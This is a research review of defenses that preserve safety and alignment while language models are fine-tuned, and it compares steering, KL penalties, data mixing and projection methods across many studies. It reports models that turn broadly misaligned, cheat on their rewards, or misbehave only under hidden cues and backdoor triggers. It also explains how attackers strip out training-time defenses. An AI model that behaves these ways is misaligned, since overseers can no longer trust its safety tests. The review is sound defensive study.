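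Nadaf removed a small persona subspace from the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct throughout training on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size gave 27.5%. Removing the persona subspace from the weight gradients instead of the activations had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). Removing it from the activations after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

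The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, with its score for this behaviour falling from 0.902 to 0. Losing bad advice is hardly a drawback, and this score isn't independent of the main result because both come from the same alignment ratings. But the experiment can't show that CAFT would let a model keep a useful skill that involves the removed directions, such as writing convincing villains, which a novelist's assistant may need to do. When Nadaf barred weight updates from a different subspace connected with misalignment, misalignment fell somewhat, but so did the model's ability to portray a bad character on request.

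Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from a misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50% across three training runs. Steering in random directions caused no such increase. This result at first seems to contradict both methods. They conclude that removing a direction can't be a general recipe.

However, their experiment subtracted a fixed vector, which is different from projecting a direction out. In the one-coordinate example, supplying −3 leaves the weights to learn 7, so the account of preventive steering predicts the rise. According to Nadaf, when Drake and Eberstadt instead projected the direction out during training, misalignment fell at both model sizes they tried.

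### What the developer has to know beforehand

Both methods need a direction for the trait before the protected training begins, so a developer has to anticipate what the data will teach. Protection against one trait only sometimes extends to others. Grant and colleagues found that steering with the evil vector at strength 5 during training on sycophantic data lowered the resulting sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. Steering with the sycophancy vector at the same strength during training on evil data lowered the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4.

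Naming the trait correctly may still not be enough to prevent it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that removing a misalignment direction from a finished model reduced bad behaviour when the direction came from that same model. But removing a direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. So two datasets can produce behaviour that a judge labels the same way but that corresponds to different directions.

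Some traits are also hard to bring out with a prompt, which leaves no contrasting answers for computing v. Riché and colleagues had this problem with hate speech, which a safety-trained model refuses to write, and with a cipher the model had not learned. The usual filter rejected every pair of answers, so they instead kept the pairs with the largest differences in trait score. Preventive steering then worked in two of their three difficult cases. A later section compares it with other methods, including in reinforcement learning.

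The right strength also depends on the data. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, steering at ε = 2 during training reduced the evil score from 34.3 to 1.3 when the training answers were moderately evil, but only from 91.7 to 33.3 when they were the most extreme. A provider that fine-tunes models on customers' data would have to choose a strength without knowing how extreme the data was.

Increasing the steering strength (ε) for safety can interfere with what the customer wants the model to learn. Grant and colleagues rewrote their evil answers in capital letters, so the data taught a harmless habit along with the harmful trait. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 99.4% capitals, but steering at ε = 2 reduced this to 50.8%. At 3 or more, steering blocked nearly all of the evil but also the capitals, and at ε = 100, the model produced gibberish. The vector was meant to represent evil, but it also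 suppressed an unrelated habit taught by the same examples.

Before a full training run, a developer can measure whether the data would push activations along a persona direction and whether adding the vector reverses that push. These measurements correctly predicted which of the evil and sycophancy vectors would protect against the other trait. They were wrong about hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B, where the push reversed strongly but the model still hallucinated. Developers therefore still need to test the trained model after a favourable measurement.

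## How well do the anchors keep dispositions while the task is learned?

A defense can preserve every disposition by stopping the model from learning anything, so a useful test must measure the new skill as well as the old behaviour. In the broadest comparison of this kind, preventive steering and a KL penalty both prevented most emergent misalignment, but each also blocked learning in one setting. Mixing a few well-chosen ordinary examples into the training data did better overall, although this method may hide some misalignment instead of preventing it.

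### Emergent misalignment against learning

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and 32B on four datasets of 6,000 examples each: insecure code, and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. They held back a tenth of each dataset for testing. To measure emergent misalignment, they asked eight open-ended questions in three formats each and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers. They also asked 30 held-back questions from the training domain to measure how much of the bad behaviour in the data the model had learned. In their view, a good defense leaves this narrow behaviour alone and only stops it from spreading beyond the training domain. Although bad medical advice is undesirable, a defense that blocks it might also block a harmless habit the customer is paying for.

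Besides the KL penalty, LDIFS and preventive steering, the comparison includes two methods that change the training data. Inoculation prompting puts an instruction to misbehave ("You are an evil, malicious assistant") before every training example and removes it after training. This is much like steering with words instead of a vector. Interleaving mixes in ordinary questions with good answers, in this case 5% as many as the fine-tuning examples. The table gives averages over the four datasets, calculated from the separate scores.

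| Share of answers (%) | Misaligned, 7B | Incoherent, 7B | Trained behaviour, 7B | Misaligned, 32B | Trained behaviour, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | – | – |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
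| Random examples mixed in | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Selected examples mixed in | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

On the 7B model, steering cut misalignment by 96.6% on average, selected examples by 94.3% and the KL penalty by about 91.5%. Each score comes from a single training run, so their ranking is uncertain. The three methods differed much more in how much of the trained behaviour they removed. Steering and the KL penalty removed a third to a half of it on the 7B model and more on the 32B model, while selected examples removed almost none.

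Steering's effect on the trained behaviour depended on the dataset. On the 32B model, it reduced bad medical advice from 64.3% of answers to 3.2%, but insecure code only from 56.7% to 46.3%. This may be because dangerous advice lies close to the evil direction in activation space, while insecure code does not.

Adjusting the strength of the KL penalty (λ) didn't remove the trade-off between keeping the trained behaviour and preventing misalignment. On the 7B model, λ = 0.03 preserved nearly all of the trained behaviour (34.4%) but left 10.7% of general answers misaligned. At λ = 0.3, misalignment almost disappeared, but the trained behaviour fell to 4.5%. On insecure code, however, λ = 0.03 cut misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and left the trained behaviour at 50.2%, compared with 51.6% for the undefended model.

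Raising the λ of LDIFS from 0.01 to 1 left misalignment, coherence and the trained behaviour about where they were without a defense. A penalty strong enough to restrain training should at least have slowed the learning of bad advice, so perhaps every setting was too weak to have an effect. If so, we can learn little from the experiment about what a stronger activation penalty would do.

### Tasks that contradict what the model knows

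A defense that holds a model near its old behaviour should struggle most with tasks that require very different behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues built such a task, OpSwap, by redefining arithmetic operators. In one version, + means multiplication and × means addition, so 4 + 2 is 8. In the hardest version, all four operators change meaning. They also used FoQA, which has reading-comprehension questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. They trained the smaller Qwen2.5 3B on school mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

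| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary arithmetic | + and × swapped | All four redefined | Faroese reading | Mathematics, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| Undefended | 37.0 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| LDIFS | 36.0 | 29.4 | 37.7 | 39.5 | – |
| Preventive steering | 36.8 | 34.9 | 39.2 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
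| Inoculation prompting | 35.9 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Random examples mixed in | 35.9 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Selected examples mixed in | 37.1 | 36.1 | 38.5 | 40.3 | – |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the redefined operators. The direction of this result is easy to explain, since the starting model is confident that 4 + 2 is 6 and the penalty punishes any departure from that answer. Its completeness is harder to explain. Suppose the starting model gives the correct new answer a probability q of one in a million. If p is the probability after training, the loss −ln p + λ × KL is lowest where

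λp[ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))] = 1

With λ = 0.1, this gives a p of just under 0.7. That penalty should make the model less sure of the new rules without preventing it from learning them. The penalty may have been stronger in practice than λ = 0.1 implies. If the code summed the penalty over 100 tokens but averaged the task loss, the effective λ would be 10, and p would stop near 0.01.

The penalty did not hurt performance on the Faroese questions, which the starting model also failed completely. The answers appear in the passage, so the starting model may already have given them a reasonable probability and failed mainly on language or format. If so, a provider that applied the penalty to every customer would get worse results only for those whose task contradicts something the model predicts with high confidence, such as a company that gives common codes unusual meanings.

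Steering reliably improved the Faroese scores. Over five runs per setting, accuracy rose steadily with steering strength, from 40.7% without steering to 48.9% at strength 5. Kaczér and colleagues don't know why steering helped, but they suggest the vector may act as a regularizer that prevents overfitting.

### Why steering failed in reinforcement learning

In the reinforcement-learning runs, accuracy after training was 90.7% without steering, 66.0% at strength 1 and 38.3% at strength 5. Kaczér and colleagues don't explain this failure, but the cause may be that the model solved few training problems while the vector was present. They measured 0.0% solved at strength 1 and 10.7% at strength 5.

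Supervised fine-tuning supplies correct answers even if the steered model would not have produced them itself. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from its own answers, so if none of them is correct, training has no correct solution to reinforce. This would explain why accuracy at strength 1 ended almost exactly where it began. It does not fully explain the fall at strength 5, where the weights may also have adapted to the vector in ways that lowered accuracy once it was removed.

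Inoculation prompting also pushed the model toward evil during training, but accuracy still reached 91.0%. The problem therefore seems to come from disturbing the activations rather than from the persona. A developer might avoid it by having the model write its answers without the vector and adding the vector only for the weight update, but Kaczér and colleagues didn't try this.

The exact figures are uncertain, because accuracy varied by about 10 points between the three runs at each strength and the test had only 100 problems. The task also gave the model no reason to misbehave, so the experiment measured how much steering interferes with reinforcement learning but not how well it prevents misbehavior. The KL penalty's effect was more predictable here. Accuracy fell from 87.7% at a strength of 0.1 to 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1.0, which is below the starting model's accuracy.

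### Choosing the examples to mix in

The method that did best overall picks ordinary examples that a misaligned model finds unlikely. Kaczér and colleagues first made several models misaligned on purpose, using other domains than the one they planned to defend against. For each candidate example, they computed the average loss per token of the answer, both for the starting model and for the misaligned models, and scored the example by

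(misaligned loss − starting loss) / (starting loss + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. If the starting model's loss is 1.0 on two examples and the misaligned models' losses are 1.5 and 1.1, the scores are about 0.5 and 0.1, so the method prefers the first. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent on general questions, so the final version discards them. For a provider running 100 fine-tuning jobs, they estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for the jobs themselves.

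With 5% selected examples, the 32B model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, clearly more than with steering. Raising the share to 20% lowered this to 0.8%, close to steering's 0.6%, and the trained behaviour stayed at 40.5%. Larger amounts of random examples reduced coherence on the 7B model with bad legal advice, where mixing in 20% raised incoherent answers from 22.7% to 33.4%.

In another variant, the starting model wrote the answers for the mixed-in questions. On the 32B model, this left 5.1% of answers misaligned but only 1.8% incoherent, compared with 7.7% for the selected examples. The variant is closely related to an output anchor. If the answers y are samples from the starting model, then

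average of −log p(y | x) = KL(p_start ‖ p) + a constant

so training on them amounts to a KL penalty on general questions. It anchors the model's ordinary behaviour without directly opposing the task. The failure on redefined arithmetic is therefore a reason to avoid anchoring outputs on the task data, and much less a reason to avoid anchoring them elsewhere.

### An independent test of Safe LoRA

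In June 2026, researchers at Canada's National Research Council published a test of Safe LoRA in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They argue that a safety result means little unless the fine-tuned model has reached a definite level of skill at its task, because developers choose their settings by task accuracy. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets for five passes. They used four LoRA settings, combining rank 16 or 64 with adapters on either two attention matrices or all linear layers. They used LlamaGuard-3 to judge the models' replies to 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections.

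Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check: GSM8K, a set of advanced science problems, multiple-choice school science questions (ARC), and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). The researchers kept the most accurate version of each model trained with ordinary LoRA, and both the most accurate and the safest versions of each model trained with Safe LoRA. The table averages their results over the four datasets.

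| Accuracy / harmful replies (%) | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.3 / 9.4 | 60.6 / 5.1 | 63.1 / 27.0 | 60.4 / 6.8 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 61.8 / 12.4 | 79.7 / 6.2 | 81.3 / 19.1 | 84.2 / 13.9 |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 58.6 / 9.3 | 78.5 / 6.3 | 82.9 / 6.6 | 85.1 / 10.6 |
| Safe LoRA, safest | 56.5 / 6.9 | 72.7 / 3.7 | 81.9 / 6.0 | 80.1 / 9.1 |

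On both Llama models, the safest Safe LoRA version produced over 40% fewer harmful replies than ordinary LoRA but lost five to seven points of overall accuracy. The loss was worst on GSM8K, where the 8B model's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. On Qwen3 4B, the most accurate Safe LoRA version was more accurate than ordinary LoRA on GSM8K (79.1% against 72.8%) and gave fewer harmful replies (6.9% against 8.5%). But on the advanced science problems, the most accurate version for Qwen3 8B was less accurate than ordinary LoRA and gave more harmful replies (9.7% against 5.7%).

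The comparison favors Safe LoRA because the table has no version of ordinary LoRA chosen for safety. When the most accurate version of each method is used, Safe LoRA gives fewer harmful replies than ordinary LoRA in 11 of the 16 model-dataset combinations and more in the other five. In the same comparison, Safe LoRA does not improve safety on average for Llama 3.1 8B.

Harm, measured after every pass, generally rose during the first one or two passes and fell later. After five passes, both 8B models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, Qwen3 4B was safer, and only the 1B model was less safe on average. Nobody has explained this recovery, and it doesn't fit the view that safety only gets worse as harmless training continues. Accuracy was usually highest after the last pass, so a developer would probably deploy that version, and a test that stopped after one pass could overstate the damage.

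### When the measurements mislead

The table overstates some of the harm because LlamaGuard-3 labelled many single-letter replies unsafe. Models trained on ARC learn to answer with a single letter, and some then answered harmful requests the same way. LlamaGuard-3 labelled 48.7% of Qwen3 4B's replies harmful after ordinary fine-tuning on ARC, compared with 5.8% or less with Safe LoRA. Much of this apparent gain in safety is probably because the model can still answer in sentences with Safe LoRA.

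The researchers recommend reporting perplexity alongside harm to catch such cases. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, and it was high for the meaningless replies. A developer could also rewrite the safety questions in the task's format, since a model that outputs only letters can still output the letter of a dangerous option.

The usual measure of emergent misalignment has the opposite flaw, because incoherent answers never count as misaligned. When Kaczér and colleagues steered the 7B model at strength 1 during training on insecure code, only 0.7% of its answers were misaligned, which would look like a success on its own, but 55.1% were incoherent, compared with 19.0% without a defense.

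The judges' scores can also differ on coherent replies. The Canadian researchers compared LlamaGuard-3, which checks whether a reply is harmful, with a SORRY-Bench judge, which checks whether the reply complies with the request. Compliance scores were generally higher than harm scores, as expected if some replies answer safely without refusing. On the 1B Llama model, harm often fell between the first and last pass while compliance rose.

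The choice of harmful prompts can also change whether a model seems to have become safer or less safe. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than before on SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on BeaverTails prompts that the researchers had selected for clearly harmful intent. So if one defense beats another by a few points on a single set of prompts with a single judge, that is weak evidence that it preserves safety better.

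### Misalignment that appears only in familiar contexts

Even a reliable judge can miss bad behaviour if the test questions don't resemble the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Each remedy made models look safe on the usual questions, but misalignment returned when a prompt contained cues from the training data.

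GPT-4o was trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat. On the usual test questions, which had nothing to do with programming, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mix. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 31.2%.

Cues unrelated to code can also trigger misaligned answers. Another GPT-4o model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question added "in the maritime industry".

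Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code worked better; with the Python cue, about 0.4% of answers were still misaligned. The triggers that remained after inoculation prompting were less predictable. GPT-4.1 models trained with an instruction to be evil later misbehaved under the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Training the model on its own answers, or including its reasoning in the data, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

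Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on data where users asked for the insecure code, for example for a class. But GPT-4.1 models trained on the same data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions also mentioned preparing class materials.

Dubiński and colleagues point out that the best method in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison is also a form of data mixing, so it may have the same weakness. Kaczér and colleagues used three question formats, but their main tables combine them, so a problem that appears in only one format would be hard to see.

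Dubiński and colleagues didn't test KL penalties or preventive steering. A KL penalty on the fine-tuning data might do better than mixed-in data, because it restrains the model most in the contexts where these cues occur, while mixed-in data restrains it elsewhere, but this is a conjecture. Nadaf applied the trigger to a model whose weights he had edited after training, and its preference for misaligned answers returned. He didn't apply the trigger to the model whose persona subspace he had removed during training, which would have tested an anchor.

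*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) provided a partial test, using a KL penalty to preserve a reference persona, such as the model's usual assistant character. In reinforcement learning that had taught models to cheat on their reward, the penalty reduced cheating from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every system prompt tested, including the one from training, and the models kept their gains in accuracy. In supervised fine-tuning, however, the penalty confined the unwanted behaviour to the training context. This helps a developer who knows that context, but an ordinary safety test would miss the behaviour. Neither experiment tested whether broad misalignment returns with a cue.

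The same team suggests why only some learned behaviour spreads to other prompts. They fine-tuned 120 models under different system prompts and compared each prompt's average activations with those under the model's default prompt. The further apart these were before training, the more the learned behaviour stayed with its own prompt (a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B). Side effects of fine-tuning under the default prompt are therefore likely to spread widely, which at least makes them easier to find.

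### Dispositions beyond refusal

Most tests of anchors measure refusals or emergent misalignment. The comparison by Elcock and colleagues, described earlier, also covered truthfulness, sycophancy and power-seeking, but only in models with 3 billion parameters. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on harmless mathematics, engineering, legal and security data, then measured how often the models endorsed statements typical of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Llama 3.1 8B endorsed these statements clearly more often after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K. With a KL penalty, the researchers found no statistically significant change.

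This is encouraging but hard to attribute to the penalty. The penalty's strength was 0.001, a hundredth of what Kaczér and colleagues used, although differences in how the code averages it could explain some of the gap. Scores for truthfulness, gender bias and toxicity stayed fairly stable under most of the training methods, so they aren't evidence that the penalty preserved anything. The penalty didn't protect refusals on GSM8K, where average jailbreak success was 11.5% with it and 8.5% without it.

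Sycophancy deserves more attention because harmless training can affect it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of six models in which long fine-tuning on ordinary instructions weakened their resistance to sycophancy. Earlier experiments found that preventive steering can lower sycophancy, but they mostly used data written to display the trait. An honest developer needs to know whether an anchor prevents the slower drift that ordinary data causes.

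The largest models in these tests of KL penalties and preventive steering have about 32 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well either method works on the leading commercial systems. There is also little evidence that laboratories use anchors as a defense. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude, but say that KL penalties and preventive steering are not common in production. KL penalties have long been a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, so they presumably mean that KL penalties are not commonly used against emergent misalignment.

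## How do the defenses fail when fine-tuning is prolonged or adversarial?

Most of the tests described so far used a fixed amount of training, on data not designed to defeat the defense. When fine-tuning lasts longer or the data is more adversarial, most defenses slow the loss of safety but don't stop it. Defenses that act during training work only while the defender controls the training. Defenses built into a model before release have given little protection against a determined attacker.

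### Training for longer

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 50 passes (about 1,560 optimizer steps) over 1,000 film-review examples, a tenth of them harmful. They report that existing defenses exceeded a harmful score of 30% within ten passes, and that some failed after only five. The constraint on opening tokens may be an exception, since it scored 25.9% after 20 passes in their main comparison. They also report that their method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), did not fail during the 50 passes.

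Another experiment tested whether a model stays safe if its weights stay close to their original values. It fine-tuned the model on 500 harmful examples, with no task data, and penalized the distance between the current and original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%, though the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88. By comparison, unpenalized training on 500 film-review examples moved the weights by more than 2.

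A model can stay closer to its original weights than another and still be less safe, because distance measures how far the weights have moved but not in which direction. Suppose a model has two weights that both start at 0. The first affects only its writing style, and the model stops refusing harmful requests when the second passes 0.5. The model still refuses at (0.90, 0) but not at (0, 0.88), which is slightly closer to the start. A distance limit of 0.4 would keep it refusing, but would also block any task that has to move the first weight by 2.

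The experiment doesn't show that every distance penalty would fail, because this one was probably tiny beside the loss on the harmful examples. With a strength of 0.01, it comes to less than 0.01 at a distance of 0.9. The experiment also shows that distance is a poor warning sign, since the harmful model had moved less than half as far as the one trained on film reviews.

A similar experiment penalized changes in activations at every layer. The harmful score rose from 12% at step 120 to 59% at step 480, while the average drift stayed at about 35, below the drift that harmless training caused. This is evidence against Vaccine's premise that embedding drift causes the loss of safety.

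This result is weaker evidence against activation penalties in general. The penalty's strength was only 0.5, and SBR fails at strengths of 5 or less. The two penalties cover different layers and tokens, so their strengths aren't strictly comparable, but SBR might well have failed at 0.5 too. Lu and colleagues also don't report how SBR performs when all the data is harmful, since they tested it only at contamination rates up to 30%.

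They attribute the failures to redundancy. A network has so many weights that many different settings satisfy any one constraint, and some of those also achieve the harmful goal. Results from Kim and colleagues fit this account, even though their task data was harmless. Freezing more of the safety-relevant weights had diminishing benefits, with average attack success falling from 34.0% with 10% of the weights frozen to 21.4% with 30%, but only to 18.4% with 50%.

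Redundancy alone can't explain the failures, because if it did, SBR would fail too. A defense's success seems to depend more on whether the easiest way to learn the harmful behaviour also changes the anchored quantity. In the two-weight example, penalizing only the second weight would preserve refusals and leave the first free to change.

### Removing the penalty afterwards

A KL penalty can suppress emergent misalignment while it is applied, but the effect may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment spreads after minimal further training without the penalty. They don't say how many steps this took.

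Soligo and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment suggests a reason. They argue that a model can become misaligned in general with a smaller change to its weights than it needs to become misaligned in one domain only, and that the general solution is more stable. For example, suppose a weight g affects answers on every topic, a weight n affects only medical answers, and the model fits a set of bad medical advice when

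2g + n = 4

Suppose a penalty holds g at 0 and slows learning, so training ends with n at 3. If someone continues training on the same data without the penalty, the gradient changes g twice as fast as n. The model then fits the data at g = 0.4 and n = 3.2, and behaves somewhat worse on every topic.

The illustration depends on the KL penalty leaving some of the bad behaviour unlearned. In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, the penalty roughly halved how much of that behaviour the 7B model learned. A provider who relies on this penalty would therefore have to keep it in every later fine-tuning run on similar data.

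### Adapting to one domain after another

Companies may adapt the same model several times as their needs change. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, then extended the sequence to finance and science, using 5,000 harmless examples per domain. Their safety score is the average of the model's percentage scores for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness, and freedom from social bias.

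| Safety score | Ordinary LoRA | Safety data mixed in | SafeGrad | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| After medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.8 |
| After law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 87.1 |
| After code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 67.4 | 85.2 |
| After finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 60.5 | 83.4 |
| After science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 54.3 | 81.6 |

Under every method, the model became less safe with each domain. After fine-tuning on code, its safety score had fallen to 61.3 with Safe LoRA, which was reapplied after each domain, and to 58.9 with Vaccine, which was applied once at the beginning. The order of the first three domains made little difference, since ordinary LoRA ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders.

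With ordinary LoRA, the model lost 13, 17 and 18 points in the first three domains. Under Springer and colleagues' fourth-power law, the second domain would have done 15 times as much damage as the first. But their law applies to a single task and uses a different measure of safety, so these results don't test it directly.

SafeAnchor, the method that lost the least safety, combines several of the anchors described earlier. It estimates a safety subspace for each layer's adapter from the Fisher information on 500 safety examples, and about eight directions capture 90% of the total. It removes all of the task gradient inside that subspace, or most of it in layers where safety is less sensitive, and adds a KL penalty on the safety examples. After fine-tuning on each domain, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts and retrains briefly if the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below its original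 value. It then recomputes the safety subspace and merges it with the old one.

Strict projection produced most of the improvement in safety, raising the score after fine-tuning on three domains from 43.6 to 79.6. Loosening the projection in some layers raised the score to 82.4 and average task performance from 58.3% to 60.8%. The KL penalty and monitoring together raised the safety score another 2.8 points, to 85.2. The complete method reached 61.4% on the tasks, compared with 62.7% for ordinary LoRA. When the subspace was not recomputed, the safety score was only 80.1, which suggests that the directions that matter for safety change as the model learns.

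SafeAnchor still lost about two points per domain, possibly because its KL penalty compares the model with its state at the end of the previous domain, not with the original model. Any safety lost in one domain then becomes part of the reference for the next. Guo and colleagues didn't test a fixed reference.

SafeAnchor's monitoring may also miss part of the decline in safety, because it checks refusals but not truthfulness or bias. The safety score combines percentages for all three, which fell by a total of 18.6 points over the first three domains. If the monitoring kept refusals within about 5% of their original rate, at least 13 of those points came from truthfulness or bias.

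The damage from ordinary LoRA is large enough to need replication. After three domains, the same three percentages, for refusals, truthfulness and bias, had fallen by a total of 143 points. Refusals can account for at most 100 of these, so truthfulness and bias must have worsened by at least 43 points combined, even though the training data was harmless. Vennemeyer and colleagues found much less damage from harmless fine-tuning, as did the Canadian researchers who tested Safe LoRA. Repeated changes of domain might do more damage than longer training on one task, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

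### Adding more harmful data

A provider can also counter harmful data by returning to safety training throughout the run. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between a phase of training on safety data and a phase on the customer's data. They found that simple alternation became unstable and protected the model less when the safety phases were too short. Lisa therefore adds a penalty to each phase for moving away from the weights w_prev at the end of the previous phase:

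phase loss = loss on that phase's data + (ρ/2)‖w − w_prev‖²

Suppose a model has a single weight w, the safety loss is ½w², and the loss on the customer's data is ½(w − 4)². Without the penalty, if each phase runs until its loss stops falling, the weight swings between 0 and 4, so the model's final safety depends on which phase came last. With the penalty at ρ = 1, the weight eventually swings between 1.33 and 2.67. At ρ = 9, it eventually stays between about 1.9 and 2.1.

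The penalty therefore steadies the compromise between the two datasets, but it doesn't return the weight to 0. It also doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model, because w_prev changes after every phase. Lu and colleagues treat Lisa as a limit on that distance, so their weight-distance experiment tests a somewhat different method.

They also compared Lisa itself with SBR and three other defenses at several contamination rates. The table gives harmful scores for Llama 3.1 8B after 20 passes over the film-review data.

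| Harmful score (%) | 5% harmful data | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 | 74.3 | 94.2 |
| Vaccine | 58.7 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 69.2 | 92.3 |
| Booster | 59.4 | 59.8 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 92.6 |
| Lisa | 52.0 | 52.5 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 94.0 |
| Constraint on the opening | 21.5 | 25.9 | 29.9 | 33.3 | 92.8 |
| SBR | 4.1 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 93.9 |

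Most of the damage was already present at 5% contamination. Raising the rate to 30% added 8 to 12 points for the four older defenses and 3 for SBR. The gaps between methods were similar on Gemma 1.1 7B, where SBR's score reached 10.3% at the highest rate.

In the backdoor attack, Vaccine and Booster gave almost no protection. Their harmful scores with the trigger present were 67.2% and 63.2%, compared with 65.7% for the undefended model. Lisa scored 31.4%, the constraint on the opening 16.9%, and SBR 4.7%.

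Lu and colleagues, who designed SBR, also ran the competing defenses, using the settings recommended in the original papers. Those settings may suit Llama 3.1 poorly, especially for Booster, whose results depend heavily on the size of its simulated step. Booster's designers reported far lower harmful scores for it on the same film-review task with Llama-2-7B. The table probably understates how well Booster works when carefully tuned.

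However, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports the same weakness in both Vaccine and Booster when fine-tuning updates every weight. The paper proposes a competing defense, PATCHER, whose protection weakened as the fine-tuning dataset grew, perhaps because larger datasets change the model in more varied ways than PATCHER's simulated attacks cover.

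Lisa barely reduced accuracy on film reviews, but this doesn't hold for every task. When Kim and colleagues tested it with harmless school mathematics data, it lowered attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20.8% to 10.0% but also lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 14.4%. On Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 70.9% and attack success from 3.6% to 4.2%. A provider would therefore have to test Lisa separately on each model it offers.

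### Blocking particular harmful directions

Some defenses try to find the directions in which harmful data pushes the weights and restrict movement along them. This works only if there are few such directions. To test whether there are, Lu and colleagues ran harmful fine-tuning eight times, each time confining the updates to a different, randomly chosen part of weight space. The harmful score exceeded 65% in every run, and the eight updates were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cosines below 0.01.

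This result is consistent with Peng and colleagues' finding that a model stays safe under small random changes to its weights. A random change picks an arbitrary point, while training searches a random region for a point that lowers the harmful loss. If almost any region contains such a point, a defender can't make the model safe by blocking harmful directions one at a time.

The result doesn't rule out every kind of projection. In the earlier example, the only harmful activation is (0.6, 0.8). The update rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but they change the layer's output on that activation by 0.6 and 0.8, so blocking one leaves the other's effect in place. GuardSpace instead removes the part of each row that lies along the activation. The rows become (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and neither changes the layer's output on that activation.

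A constraint on inputs can cover a huge number of update directions at once, but only for the inputs the defender has sampled. Lu and colleagues didn't test GuardSpace, so their results don't show whether it would still work after 50 passes.

### When someone else runs the training

An anchor applied during training exists only in the training program, not in the weights, so anyone who downloads the starting model can fine-tune it without the anchor by setting the penalty's strength, λ, to zero. Lisa's safety phases and the vector in preventive steering also exist only during training, and an attacker can skip them too. GuardSpace places its projector inside the network, but someone who holds the weights can remove it.

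A model released after fine-tuning with an anchor can still lose its safety behaviour if someone fine-tunes it further without the anchor. The anchor is meant to preserve the starting model's safety behaviour, which ordinary fine-tuning can already remove. Soligo and colleagues, for example, found that a model lost its protection once training continued without the anchor.

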